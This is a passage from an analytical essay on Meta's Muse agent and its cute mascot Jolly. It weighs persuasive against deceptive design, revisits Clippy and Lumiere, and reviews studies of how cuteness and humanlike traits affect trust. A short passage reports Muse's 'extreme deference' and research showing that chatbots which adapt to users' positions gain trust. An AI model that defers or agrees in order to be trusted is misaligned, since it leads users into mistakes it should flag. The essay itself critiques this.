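The point about emotional data fits least well here, because an inbox is valuable to an agent whether or not its owner feels anything about the avatar. It applies better to what people volunteer in conversation, as Song did.

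### A test for persuasion and deception

Persuasive design is design meant to change what users believe or do. Much of it, such as a reminder to take a walk, bothers nobody. A deceptive pattern steers users into choices they would not make if they were well informed. A design can affect people strongly or work through their feelings without being deceptive. A charity may use a photograph of a flooded village to upset people, but many donors would still give if they knew exactly why the charity had chosen it. A ticked box that adds insurance to a plane ticket is deceptive even though it upsets nobody, because it depends on buyers failing to notice it.

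This suggests testing a design by asking whether users would make the same choice if they were first told what they are agreeing to, what could go wrong and how the design is meant to make them feel. The design is persuasive if they would, and deceptive, at least for them, if they would not.

The table applies the test to four cases. The third is invented, to show where the line would be.

| Case | What a well-informed user would do | Result |
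|---|---|---|
| Jolly shops in headphones in an advertisement | Perhaps still try Muse, since trying it commits them to little | Persuasive |
| A cute avatar appears beside a clear request to read email | Agree if they want help with email, refuse if only the avatar had reassured them | Persuasive for some users, deceptive for others |
| An avatar cries when the user refuses access | Often refuse anyway, and resent the tears | Deceptive |
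| Meta trains its models on users' interactions unless they opt out | In some cases, opt out | Deceptive for users who would have opted out, with or without a character |

The concern that cuteness lowers people's guard applies only weakly to Jolly as a mascot. Advertisements with Jolly can make Muse seem harmless, but a person who sees one still has to install the app, connect an account and choose what Muse may do with it, and has a chance at each step to learn what the advertisement left out.

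Avatars are harder to judge because they can be present when the user decides. The same avatar may only brighten the screen for one person but determine another's decision. Only evidence about users, not Meta's intentions, can show how many people are in each group. Sessa compares cuteness to a Trojan horse but says it need not be a deliberate strategy of manipulation. Lidia Velkova, a consultant quoted by 何, is more critical, calling these features purposeful design choices and worrying that they encourage people to share more and question less.

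Users who don't want their data used for training have to find the setting and switch it off themselves, as Bailo and Nicholls point out. This default has nothing to do with cuteness, and changing it would probably do more to protect people from choices they didn't know they were making than making Jolly less cute would.

By this test, Muse persuaded Song, because she knew about Meta's reputation, noticed the character's appeal and shared her information anyway. But a person can make an informed choice and still dislike how a product led her to it. The test also applies only at the moment of choice, so it doesn't cover Dellinger's forgotten permissions. Someone might have a good reason to connect an account in September but no reason to keep it connected by Christmas. A regular reminder of what Muse can access would address this.

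### The reply that all branding tries to be liked

Jolly's defenders can say that companies have always used likeable characters. The Wall Street Journal joked, in a passage Lee reproduces, that if the Jolly Green Giant could get children to eat vegetables, a sweet triangle with a face might win over AI sceptics. On this view, it seems unfair to object to Jolly, a smiling egg, on a billboard while accepting a smiling giant on a tin of peas.

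The reply is right that wanting to be liked is not deceptive. Critics also have to accept that a plain design makes an impression. Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, said in September that the new Siri was "not designed to be your friend", and *Cute AI mascots* describes it as greyer, plainer and resistant to long conversations. Some people will find that professional and conclude that Siri is reliable, with no better evidence than people who conclude that Jolly is safe.

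But the comparison with peas leaves out what the customer is risking. A shopper who trusts the giant too much loses the price of a tin and notices the problem when they eat the peas. A Muse user who trusts an avatar too much may give the agent lasting access to their inbox, and may never learn about a mistake in an email they didn't check. The giant makes peas look harmless, which they are, but an agent that can write to someone's employer isn't harmless in the same way, even if it usually works well.

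Medicines are a closer comparison, because drug companies also use cartoon characters to sell products that can both help and hurt people. In the United States, their television advertisements have to state the main risks. Meta could keep Jolly in its advertisements and also show the risks of its agent, for example by having Jolly hold up an order for the wrong shoes while the user catches the mistake.

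## The view that the mascot is publicity, and what happened to Clippy

Ed Zitron was talking about why the mascots exist when he told Sataua that they were "entirely marketing". Companies pay for marketing because it changes what people do, so Jolly could still affect how people use Muse even if Zitron is right.

Zitron's description fits Jolly better than it fits OpenAI's Dots, whose movement shows users that an agent is working. Justin Joseph also sees the characters' value as publicity. A character can keep appearing in social media posts, merchandise and lessons on how to use a product, and he compared launching one to "launching a celebrity into popular culture".

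### The Jolly campaign

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, did much of the promotion himself. Around the time of Connect, he spent days posting AI-generated pictures of Jolly on X, and Dellinger thought spreading the character looked like Wang's personal project. Landymore (2026), in *People Are Already Lusting After Meta's New AI Assistant Muse*, describes several of the pictures. One showed Jolly winking over its shoulder, apparently to promote Muse's connection to Box, a cloud storage service. Another put Jolly on a bed between two men, copying a scene from the film *Challengers*. Wang captioned a third "some of y'all way too thirsty for muse", and other people responded with cruder pictures.

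These jokes support Zitron's view more than the billboards do, because innuendo is better suited to getting people talking than to reassuring them about their inboxes. On 24 September, Wang celebrated an appearance on Pop Crave, a celebrity news account, by writing that Muse was "finally an a-lister". His captions call the character Muse, not Jolly, so each joke also repeats the product's name.

Spotify and GitHub's versions of Jolly gave both companies a livelier way to announce a technical connection, and gave Meta publicity among their customers. People would probably be more likely to send a friend a picture of a furry egg than to mention that Spotify now works with an AI agent. The billboards and television advertisements reached people who don't follow technology executives on X.

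Research reported by the BBC and cited by Creative Bloq found that campaigns with mascots are 37% more likely to increase a company's market share. The research predates the boom in generative AI, and companies that invest in a mascot may also spend more on the rest of their campaign.

### What the App Store charts show

If Jolly made Muse popular, Muse should have been less popular before Jolly arrived, and it did start modestly. InternetUA's *Застосунок Meta Muse посів друге місце в App Store США* (2026) reports about 83,000 iPhone downloads of Muse in the United States in the app's first few days, whereas Threads, Meta's rival to X, had 4.3 million American downloads on its first day. On Android, Muse ranked 338th among productivity apps.

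Muse then rose quickly in the American App Store, from fourth place on 9 September to second by 11 September (Sunil, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch*). It took first place from ChatGPT on 18 September (Hall, 2026, *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app*) and reached the top of Google Play a day later (Begeek, 2026, *Muse*). It was still first in the American App Store on 22 September, the day before Connect (Revell, 2026, *Meta's Muse becomes App Store's hottest download*), and was also first in Canada that day (Quintet, 2026, *Meta’s Muse Hits #1 in Canada, Outpaces ChatGPT’s Early Downloads*).

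Muse's rank did not change after Connect. Begeek found it still first in both American app stores on 27 September. Jolly came too late to explain the app's rise. It may still have increased downloads, but the rank would not show this because Muse was already first.

The available download estimates are too rough to show whether there was such an effect. Slashdot's *Meta's New 'Personal AI Agent' Muse Beats ChatGPT in Downloads* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report, cites an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower of more than 2.5 million downloads by Monday 21 September. Begeek cites the same firm's estimate of more than 3.4 million by Thursday. That is about 300,000 downloads a day during the week of Connect, compared with fewer than 200,000 a day in the two weeks before. But downloads had been growing by an average of almost 55% a day until 17 September, so the rate just before Connect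 was probably well above the two-week average. Two other firms' estimates of the total, 2.3 million and 4.3 million, differ by more than that whole week's growth.

Begeek also reports that Muse's daily users rose by 27% on the Wednesday of Connect. Jolly may have contributed, but the features Meta announced may have too. These included live video with an avatar, control of a Mac and a dedicated email address. Meta had also been promoting Muse inside its own apps since 9 September, and by 22 September Muse was among the ten brands that spent the most on advertising.

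Users could make avatars from the start, so Muse's early success is also weaker evidence against characters in general than against Jolly. In *Meta's Amusing Muse*, published a week before Connect, Siegler (2026) called Muse "pretty great" and the avatar the most visible of its user-friendly touches. He named his Moneypenny, after the secretary in the James Bond films, and liked how the avatar showed when it was working. But he thought the key to Muse was the range of accounts it could connect to.

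Meta could measure Jolly's effect by showing advertisements with Jolly to half of a randomly chosen group and plain ones to the other half. It could then compare how many people in each half installed Muse and what they had let it access a month later. If Jolly increased installations but not access, it would be little more than successful publicity. If people who saw Jolly also connected more accounts, Zitron could still be right about why Meta made the character, but Jolly would matter much more than he suggests.

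### Microsoft Bob and the research behind it

Clippy, now a byword for bad software, drew on serious research. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University found that people apply social rules to computers even though they know computers have no feelings. In one of Nass's experiments, people took a lesson from a computer and then rated its performance. Those who rated it on the same computer were kinder than those who used a different one, much as people are kinder about a teacher to the teacher's face. When asked, they denied having been polite to a machine. Reeves and Nass described this research in *The Media Equation* (1996).

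Microsoft consulted both of them on Microsoft Bob, which it released in 1995. Bob replaced the usual Windows screen with a cartoon house. Users clicked on objects in its rooms to open programs, and cartoon guides, including a dog called Rover, told them what they could do. Many people found Bob childish, and it needed a more powerful computer than many families owned. Bob sold badly, and Microsoft dropped it within about a year.

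The experiments gave Microsoft little reason to add a cartoon dog to its software. In the politeness study, people responded socially to a computer that displayed only text. If people respond this way to plain text, a company should pay attention to how polite its software is, whether or not the software has a face.

### How Lumiere inferred what users wanted

Microsoft Research began the Lumière project in 1993. Eric Horvitz and his colleagues wanted software that could work out what a person was trying to do and whether they would welcome help. *The Lumière Project* (1998) describes their work.

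They began by checking whether human experts could do this. People worked on tasks in Microsoft Excel while experts watched their screens from another room and sent advice. The experts could often guess what someone wanted, but they were rarely certain, and wrong guesses caused problems. Although the researchers had described the help system as experimental, people took its advice seriously and began trying the features it mentioned. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed correctly and sent more advice of the same kind.

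An agent such as Muse could make the same mistake. Suppose it offers to organise a man's recipes, which he had never thought of doing, and he agrees out of curiosity. If the agent treats his agreement as proof that he wanted the recipes organised, it will offer him more tasks like it.

The Lumiere prototype for Excel worked in four steps:

1. It turned clicks and keystrokes into more meaningful events. Opening several menus without choosing anything suggested that the user was searching for something, and a sudden pause suggested that they were stuck.
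2. It used a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, to estimate what the user wanted and whether they needed help. Recent events counted for more than older ones.
3. It took account of the user's skill, using a profile that it kept from one session to the next.
4. It offered help only if the probability that the user needed it was above a threshold, which the user could change.

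Horvitz explained how to choose such a threshold in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a simplified version, let *p* be the probability that the user wants something done, *B* the benefit of doing it if they do, and *C* the cost of doing it if they don't. Acting is worthwhile on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose help with a letter saves someone a minute if they want it and wastes five seconds if they don't. The program should offer help if the chance that they want it is above 5/65, or about 8%. Now suppose an agent can buy shoes without asking. The right pair saves its user five minutes, but returning the wrong pair takes an hour. The agent should be more than 60/65, or about 92%, sure that a pair is right before buying it.

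The same calculation explains why an approval step is useful. Asking takes the user a few seconds, so an agent that is 70% sure should ask about the shoes rather than buy them or give up.

### What the Office Assistant left out

Microsoft introduced the Office Assistant in Office 97. Its default character was a paperclip named Clippit, which people came to call Clippy. Users could replace it with other characters, including a bouncing red ball called The Dot.

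The Assistant used Bayesian methods to interpret questions that users typed, but a simpler set of rules, based on only a few recent actions, determined when Clippy appeared with a tip. The Assistant kept no lasting profile of its user and did not estimate their skill. Most importantly, it did not weigh the chance that someone needed help against how disruptive an interruption would be. Horvitz later wrote that his team had worried beforehand that the rules would distract people.

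The best-known tip appeared when someone began a document with "Dear" and a name. Clippy said they seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help. A teenager writing to an employer for the first time might welcome the offer, but a secretary who had written a thousand letters got it too. Although she could tick a box to stop that tip, the Assistant did not learn from her letters that she was an expert. Lumiere's profile would have lowered its estimate of the chance that she needed help until it fell below even an 8% threshold.

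### Why people disliked Clippy

Luke Swartz studied the reaction to Clippy in *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, his 2003 Stanford thesis. Using existing theory, a qualitative study of users and an experiment, he found that people's responses to such characters were influenced by the character's appearance, the label people put on it, and its behaviour, such as whether it followed social etiquette. These influences also affected one another. Clippy's unpopularity therefore doesn't show that people dislike cartoon faces as such.

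The work of Nass and Reeves suggests that Microsoft may have made matters worse by giving Clippy a face, because this raised the standard of behaviour that people expected. People find an ordinary pop-up message annoying, but they rarely think of it as rude. They are more likely to judge a character with eyes and eyebrows as they would a colleague, and they would soon dislike a colleague who kept interrupting and never remembered what they had said.

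Nass later tried to make Clippy more likeable, as he recounts in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* (2010). His version asked whether its help had been useful. If the user said no, Clippy said it was angry too and offered to help them complain to Microsoft. Nass showed it to 25 people and reports that all of them loved it, although its help was no better.

This was a small demonstration, and people may simply have enjoyed the joke. Still, both sides of the argument over Jolly can use it. It suggests that good manners can make people like a character they had disliked, and also that people can become fond of a helper for reasons unrelated to how well it helps. Clippy gained their sympathy partly by taking their side against the company that made it, and a Muse avatar could do the same.

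Microsoft removed Clippy gradually. It switched the Office Assistant off by default in Office XP in 2001, stopped installing it by default in Office 2003 and left it out of Office 2007. Microsoft had introduced Clippy to help people, but ended up using it as publicity in the advertising for Office XP, which joked that the new software was so easy to use that the paperclip had lost its job.

### Comparing Clippy with Muse

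Jolly cannot interrupt anyone from a billboard, so the useful comparison is between Clippy and Muse with an avatar.

| | Clippy | Muse with an avatar |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Explained Office features and offered templates | Sends email, fills in forms and prepares purchases |
| Interruption | Appeared over the document when a rule applied | Contacts the user about changes and approvals, and lists suggestions in an "Ideas" tab |
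| Memory | Kept no lasting profile | Stores what it learns about its user |
| Access | Recent actions in Office | Any email, calendar, social media and shopping accounts the user connects |
| Cost of an error | Usually a few seconds | Possibly money, privacy or a damaged relationship |

Muse is more competent than Clippy, so it has a better chance of being popular. People will forgive a lot of chatter from an agent that gets them a refund, whereas Clippy mostly offered advice that experienced users did not need. But Muse's mistakes are also more serious, because it can act for the user, for example by sending a letter, while Clippy could only make suggestions.

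Muse is still intrusive in some of the ways Clippy was. Bell (2026), in *Extended musings on Meta Muse*, reports a general view that it can intrude on conversations and create busywork around tasks that did not previously exist. He also mentions its "extreme deference", a fault Clippy didn't have. The Ideas tab is a less intrusive way to make suggestions, because people can look at it when they have time. Siegler thinks it also helps people who don't know what to ask for. Clippy was meant to help the same people, but the tab can do so without interrupting everyone else.

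Clippy annoyed people because it didn't remember them from one day to the next. Muse can remember that someone hates phone calls or always flies from the same airport, so it should need to ask fewer questions. But its memory creates a different problem, because Meta's servers hold a growing record of the person's life.

The biggest difference is how people discover mistakes. Clippy made its mistakes in front of users, who could see at once that its offer was unwanted. If Muse sends a landlord the wrong moving date, its avatar could keep charming the user, who may not find out about the mistake until the landlord has let the flat to someone else.

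People who disliked Clippy ignored it or switched it off, which gave them some protection from its mistakes. Users have much less reason to ignore or switch off an agent that is pleasant and usually right, even if its rare mistakes are serious. Critics who predict that Jolly will fail as Clippy did are therefore worrying about the less dangerous outcome. If people hated Jolly, Meta would be embarrassed, but they would probably use the agent more carefully.

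Several lessons from Clippy still apply to AI agents. An agent should remember when people refuse its help, and it should be more certain before acting when a mistake would do more harm. People should be able to remove a character without losing the tool behind it. A designer who adds a face should expect people to judge the agent's manners more strictly.

A character's behaviour can also draw attention to risk. *Meet Apple's New Brand Mascot, 'Lil Finder Guy'*, from Muse by Clios (an advertising publication unrelated to Meta's agent), describes the fox that represents the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask. The fox began as a mascot, and designers later made it part of the software. It looks away when users type a password, which reminds them to keep it secret. The gesture doesn't secure the wallet, so it could also give users a false sense of safety. The fox would be more useful if it looked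 alarmed when someone was about to send money to an address they had never used.

### Microsoft's Mico

Microsoft tried again in October 2025 with Mico, a colourful blob that reacts as people talk to Copilot, the company's AI assistant. Microsoft was aware of the comparison with Clippy, and let users turn Mico into Clippy by tapping it repeatedly. Landymore notes that Microsoft marketed Mico far less than Meta marketed Jolly.

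Siegler writes that a "weird cloud blob cute thing" for Copilot "didn't last long", and links this to Microsoft's constant changes to the product. He doesn't name the character, and the description could also fit an animated face that Microsoft tested for Copilot a few months before Mico, so his remark is poor evidence that Microsoft withdrew Mico. Nor does it suggest that users drove the character out, as they had Clippy.

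Siegler thought the idea was worth trying. He thought a character works best for an assistant that stays with its user over time, rather than for a chatbot or a coding tool. If he is right, what happened to Copilot's face is a poor guide to how people will respond to Muse's avatar, since Muse can continue an errand while they sleep.

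## Whether cute and humanlike characters raise trust

No published experiment appears to have tested whether Jolly or OpenAI's Dots make people trust an AI agent more. Both are less than three months old, and researchers usually need longer than that to run and publish an experiment. The closest evidence comes from studies of people with babyish faces and of machines with human names, voices or manners.

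Most experiments vary either cuteness or humanlikeness, not both. Jolly is much more cute than humanlike, while Muse seems humanlike mostly because it has a name, remembers things and writes like a person. An experiment that gives a chatbot a human name is therefore better evidence about the effect of Muse's manner than about the effect of Jolly's looks.

Researchers often describe the size of an effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

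### Baby-faced executives in a crisis

People tend to see adults with large eyes, a high forehead, a small nose and a small chin as kinder, warmer and more honest than other adults, but also as weaker and more naive. The usual explanation is that humans evolved to feel protective of infants and extend some of those feelings to adults who look like infants.

*Babyfaces, Trait Inferences, and Company Evaluations in a Public Relations Crisis* (Gorn, Jiang and Johar, 2008) reviews evidence that these impressions affect decisions. People rated baby-faced applicants higher for jobs that required warmth, and mature-faced applicants higher for jobs that required shrewdness. In a 1992 study, a baby-faced speaker persuaded people more than a mature-faced one when the audience considered the speaker untrustworthy. If mascots work the same way, Jolly could help Meta more than it would help a company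 that people already trust.

Gorn and colleagues then ran four experiments with university students. In the first, 134 students read an invented news story about a drug company whose new medicine had given some users headaches. The chief executive denied knowing about the problem. The researchers had altered one photograph of him to look either baby-faced or mature-faced, and each student saw one of the two faces. The share of users with side effects was 1%, 10% or 20%, depending on the version of the story.

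In the second experiment, 194 students read the same story while remembering a number. Some had to remember one digit, and others had to remember seven, which left them less attention for the story. The table shows how honest the students thought the executive was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Readers | Users with side effects | Baby face | Mature face |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 1% | 3.55 | 2.89 |
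| First experiment | 10% | 3.68 | 3.20 |
| First experiment | 20% | 2.82 | 3.13 |
| Second experiment, one digit | 1% | 3.55 | 3.13 |
| Second experiment, one digit | 20% | 3.19 | 3.35 |
| Second experiment, seven digits | 1% | 3.72 | 3.22 |
| Second experiment, seven digits | 20% | 3.72 | 3.29 |

In the first experiment, the baby-faced executive had an advantage when the crisis was mild (*d* of about 0.65). The advantage disappeared when the crisis was severe, with a fifth of users getting headaches. But students who had to keep seven digits in mind thought him more honest even in the severe crisis. Most of them could still recall the percentage afterwards, so they knew how bad the crisis was, but it hadn't changed their view of him. Gorn and colleagues conclude that people automatically infer honesty from a baby face, and correct the inference only if they have evidence against it and attention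 to spare.

The groups were small, with about two dozen students each. In the second experiment, distraction had a statistically significant effect (one that chance alone would rarely produce) on students' opinion of the company but not on their ratings of the executive's honesty.

Jolly's critics and defenders may both be right, but about different situations. Someone who glances at Jolly on a billboard while looking for a parking space is like the distracted students, while someone who has just read about a security flaw in Muse and has time to think is like the students who could concentrate on the severe crisis.

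The third experiment showed that people can learn to distrust a baby face. The researchers asked 111 students to memorise the faces and offences of six supposed criminals. For half the students, they paired baby faces with deliberate offences, such as driving at 150 kilometres an hour in a 30-kilometre zone, and mature faces with minor ones. These students then rated the baby-faced executive as less honest (2.90) than the mature-faced one (3.52). The other students, who had learned the opposite pairing, still rated the baby-faced executive as more honest. None of the students reported seeing a link between the two tasks. If several cute agents became known for deceiving their users, people might trust other cute agents less.

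The fourth experiment is the most relevant to an agent that handles money. In it, 98 students read that the drug company had appointed a new chief executive and rated the choice from 1 to 8. When the previous executive had deceived customers, students rated a baby-faced successor higher than a mature-faced one (4.87 versus 4.21). When the previous executive had been too trusting, they rated the mature-faced successor higher (4.40 versus 3.83) because they expected him to be more vigilant.

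People need an agent to be both honest and vigilant. A user might feel sure that Jolly would never cheat them but doubt that it would notice a fake shoe shop. Cuteness could increase their trust in Muse's motives and reduce their trust in its judgement. A survey with only a question about overall trust in Muse would not measure either change.

All of this evidence concerns human faces. Because Meta chose Jolly's face, people have a good reason to discount it that they don't have with a real executive, who didn't choose his. But they would have to think about who designed the character, and the distracted students did not make even a simpler correction.

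### A self-driving car called Iris

The best-known experiment on humanlike features and trust, reported in *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. Another had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features. A third had the same self-driving car, but with a name, Iris, and a recorded woman's voice, though no face. The voice explained the car's features using nearly the same script as the experimenter.

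After a drive of about six minutes, participants answered eight questions about trust, such as how confident they were that the car would drive the next course safely. On a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. The researchers had designed this crash to be almost impossible to avoid. They measured how much each person's heart rate rose and how startled the person looked.

Waytz and colleagues averaged the answers and the physical reactions into one score. On this score, people trusted Iris more than the unnamed self-driving car (*d* = 0.48). On the answers alone, the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the effect therefore came from how calmly people reacted to the crash, and a familiar voice might have kept them calm for reasons other than trust.

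The car's abilities had a bigger effect on how much people said they trusted it. They reported much more trust in the unnamed self-driving car than in the ordinary one (*d* = 0.98). They did not like Iris significantly more than the unnamed car, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that people trust a character because they are fond of it.

Waytz and colleagues think people trusted Iris because it seemed to have a mind. To measure this, they asked how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. These questions are close to asking whether it was a good driver. Unsurprisingly, people who gave higher ratings also trusted the car more, and the same could be true of a car that nobody thought of as a person.

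### Combining many studies

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, found only a weak link between how humanlike people thought a service robot was and how much they trusted it. The robots ranged from chatbots to the humanoid Pepper. Across 24 results from 2,365 people, the correlation was 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Humanlikeness therefore accounted for less than 4% of the variation in trust.

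The link between humanlike design and trust also varies widely around the average. The estimated correlation ranges from −0.40 to 0.78, depending on the robot and the situation, so in some settings people trust a humanlike robot less. The correlation with liking was much stronger, at 0.53, and more consistent. A company can therefore have some confidence that a humanlike design will make people like its agent, but it can't assume they will also trust it.

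The same researchers looked at what changes the link between humanlikeness and willingness to use a robot, which was 0.35 overall. It was stronger for important services, such as banking, than for less important ones, but this difference disappeared once they accounted for other features of the studies. The link was about as strong for cute robots (0.31) as for others (0.37). This last result compares how much humanlikeness matters for cute and plain robots, not how willing people are to use each kind, so it doesn't rule out an effect of cuteness itself.

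A correlation between humanlikeness and trust also doesn't show which came first. Someone whose robot has worked well for a month may come to trust it and, as a result, start describing it as if it were a person.

Many of these comparisons also leave out human staff, as Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) point out. A name seems to help automated agents by making them seem more human, but customers also respond better to human employees when names are used. If a name helps both equally, it doesn't narrow the gap between them. In *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, a meta-analysis of 1,191 effect sizes, Miederer (2026) finds that customers still tend to react more negatively to automated agents than to human ones. A character that raised trust a little could therefore leave an agent much less trusted than a human assistant.

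### Names and personalities for chatbots

Most of the research in these meta-analyses is older than today's chatbots. Modern chatbots converse fluently without a face or a name, so a character may add less to people's trust than it did with earlier machines.

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, began by having 1,100 people in ten countries talk to a chatbot for about four minutes, then asking them what made it seem human or not. About a third mentioned how the conversation flowed, and more than a fifth mentioned how quickly it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth. The chatbot had no animated face, so their answers don't show whether one would have made a difference.

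The researchers then ran an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Everyone talked to the same OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and knew that it was an AI. The researchers changed two things about it:

- **Design.** In the humanlike version, the chatbot had a local name (Alex in English), a human emoji, an informal style and replies that varied in speed and length. In the machinelike version, it had a robot emoji and a neutral, consistent style.
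- **Sociability.** In one version, the chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked friendly questions and adapted to the user's style. In the other, it was factual and kept to the task.

The most humanlike combination seemed more human to people than the least humanlike one, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. But it did not seem more competent or intelligent, and people did not report significantly more trust or behave differently in a game that tested trust. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust depends on whether people think a system is capable and shares their goals, and that a human manner alone does not change those judgements.

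This is the best direct evidence against the claim that humanlike design makes people trust AI more, but it applies only partly to Muse. Participants talked about everyday subjects, such as food, and didn't have to decide whether to let the chatbot read their email. The survey measured trust in AI in general, which a chat of a few minutes might not change even if it changed someone's opinion of Alex. An emoji of a person is also a much weaker stimulus than an animated character that its user has designed and named.

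The results varied by country. In Brazil, people reported more trust in AI after talking to a humanlike chatbot. In Japan, people who talked to the version with the humanlike design but without the warm manner reported less trust. The researchers suggest that Japanese users, who are more familiar with humanlike machines, may be quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic.

It is too early to draw firm conclusions from these differences. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and the researchers call the comparisons exploratory. They compared three humanlike versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. At the usual significance threshold, about five would look like real effects even if the chatbot's design had changed nothing. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about assuming that Jolly will have the same effect in Tokyo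 as in Chicago.

*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of university students, also found no significant link between how humanlike students thought ChatGPT was and how much they trusted it. Frequent users trusted it more, and students who better understood how such models work trusted it less. The survey can't show what caused these differences, since people may use ChatGPT often because they already trust it.

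### Warmth and competence

Cuteness mainly makes a character seem warm. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested how much warmth contributes to trust with 115 people in Los Angeles, most of them young adults. In one half of the study, 58 people exchanged messages with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of warmth and of competence. Each person tried all nine combinations and rated them on seven-point scales.

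| Change in the chatbot | Increase in trust | Increase in humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence, from minimal to maximal | 2.3 points | No significant change |
| Warmth, from minimal to medium | 0.5 points | 1.0 points |
| Warmth, from minimal to maximal | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did. That ratio depends partly on how bad the researchers made the least competent chatbot, because almost anyone would distrust a chatbot that gave poor answers. Differences in competence are likely to be smaller and harder to notice among the chatbots people can choose from, so warmth could have more influence on which ones they trust.

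Additional warmth stopped helping once the chatbot was moderately friendly. If the same is true of characters, an agent that already writes in a friendly way might gain little trust from a cuter avatar.

Kadambi and colleagues also found no sign that the effect of warmth depended on competence. A friendly manner seems to have raised trust in the incompetent chatbot about as much as in the competent one. This should worry people who want calibrated trust, because warmth raised trust without helping users tell the two chatbots apart.

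The other 57 participants interacted with chatbots that showed different kinds of empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when a chatbot seemed to understand how the user felt, but did not rise significantly when it seemed to share the user's feelings. This slightly favours an avatar that responds to what someone says over one that merely looks moved by it.

Other experiments on service chatbots tested a humanlike appearance separately from signs that a chatbot could act independently. Appearance made no significant difference to customers' satisfaction. Signs of independence raised satisfaction by making the chatbot seem more competent. Emotional expressions made it seem warmer but did not raise satisfaction. These results suggest that Muse's ability to continue an errand after its user closes the app would impress people more than Jolly's appearance.

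Behaving like a companion may even reduce trust in a chatbot. *CompanionSim* (2026) reports two studies, one of 628 people in the United States and the other of 3,646 in several countries. In at least one of them, companion-like behaviour lowered people's ratings of how likeable and humanlike a chatbot was, their emotional trust in it and their trust in its competence. Claims about a relationship with the user consistently lowered all four ratings. In one analysis, women rated companion-like chatbots lower, but ratings from men and from the younger half of participants did not change significantly.

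The effects were small, but they go against Justin Joseph's suggestion that a companion-like character will make an agent seem safer. An avatar that tells its user it missed them might put some people off. The results are less of a problem for Jolly, which can look friendly in an advertisement without claiming to be a friend. Reminders that a chatbot was an AI also made it seem less likeable and lowered people's trust in its competence, so companies have an incentive to leave them out too.

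A chatbot can also gain trust by agreeing with people. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) reports an experiment in which people talked to either a chatbot that adapted its position to theirs or one that kept its own. The adaptable chatbot provoked less resistance, and people who felt less resistance trusted the chatbot's judgement more. Compliments did not significantly reduce resistance, but they made the chatbot seem more like a social presence, which was associated with higher trust.

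The deference that Bell noticed in Muse might raise trust more than its avatar does. But a chatbot's agreement is poor evidence that it is right, and an agent that defers to its user will sometimes help them make a mistake, whatever its avatar looks like.

### Trust after something goes wrong

Customers who contact a company about a broken product are often already angry, and a humanlike chatbot can make this worse. In one experiment, people imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken, and then described the problem to a chatbot. Some dealt with an "Automated Customer Service Center", and others with Jamie, a chatbot that had a picture and called itself "I". The researchers made some participants angry by adding delays and unhelpful phone calls to the story. They also ran a separate version designed to make people sad.

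| Participants' mood | Plain chatbot | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.16 stars | 3.44 stars |
| Angry | 2.58 stars | 2.09 stars |
| Sad | 1.90 stars | 2.53 stars |

The small difference among people in a neutral mood could easily have been due to chance. Angry people were less satisfied with Jamie, and sad people were more satisfied. The researchers think that people expect more from a humanlike chatbot, and that anger makes them quicker to blame and punish it when it disappoints them. Sad people are less inclined to retaliate.

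A further experiment, in which all the participants were angry, tested this explanation. When the chatbot fully answered the customer's questions, its name and picture did not affect how people rated the company. When it left matters unclear, people rated the company 4.28 out of 7 after dealing with Jamie, 4.69 after dealing with a version that had Jamie's name but no picture, and 5.06 after dealing with the plain chatbot. The difference between the two versions of Jamie was too small to establish that the picture itself lowered ratings, but the pattern suggests that each humanlike feature raises people's expectations.

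The same researchers found similar evidence in 461,689 conversations between real customers and a telecommunications company's chatbot, whose avatar was a cartoon of a young woman. Among customers who used angry words, those who addressed the chatbot by name tended to give it lower ratings. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiments, because customers chose whether to use the name and rated only about 7.5% of conversations.

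These results are consistent with what happened to Clippy, whose face seems to have made people less tolerant of its behaviour. They also suggest that Muse's avatar could be a disadvantage when someone complains about an order, unless Muse can fix the problem.

The crash in the driving simulator had the opposite effect. People blamed Iris less than the unnamed self-driving car (*d* = 0.44), but another driver had clearly caused that crash. A character might similarly reduce the blame on an agent when a shop sends the wrong shoes despite a correct order, but increase it when the agent chose the wrong size and then failed to arrange a return.

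None of these experiments followed the same people over several weeks as an agent made mistakes, so they can't show how long trust in a character lasts. Also, the angry customers were already angry before the chatbot said anything. Someone who has relied on Muse for months may forgive an error that would put off a new user, whether or not their avatar is cute.

Lowering people's expectations may make disappointment less likely. In the last of the experiments on angry customers, a humanlike chatbot no longer did worse with angry people when they expected less of it from the start. Meta could use Jolly to lower expectations, for example by showing it asking for help with a task it can't do. So far, Jolly's advertisements have shown it dressed for one task after another, which encourages people to expect an agent that is good at all of them.

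## Whether a cute character changes what people share, spend and check

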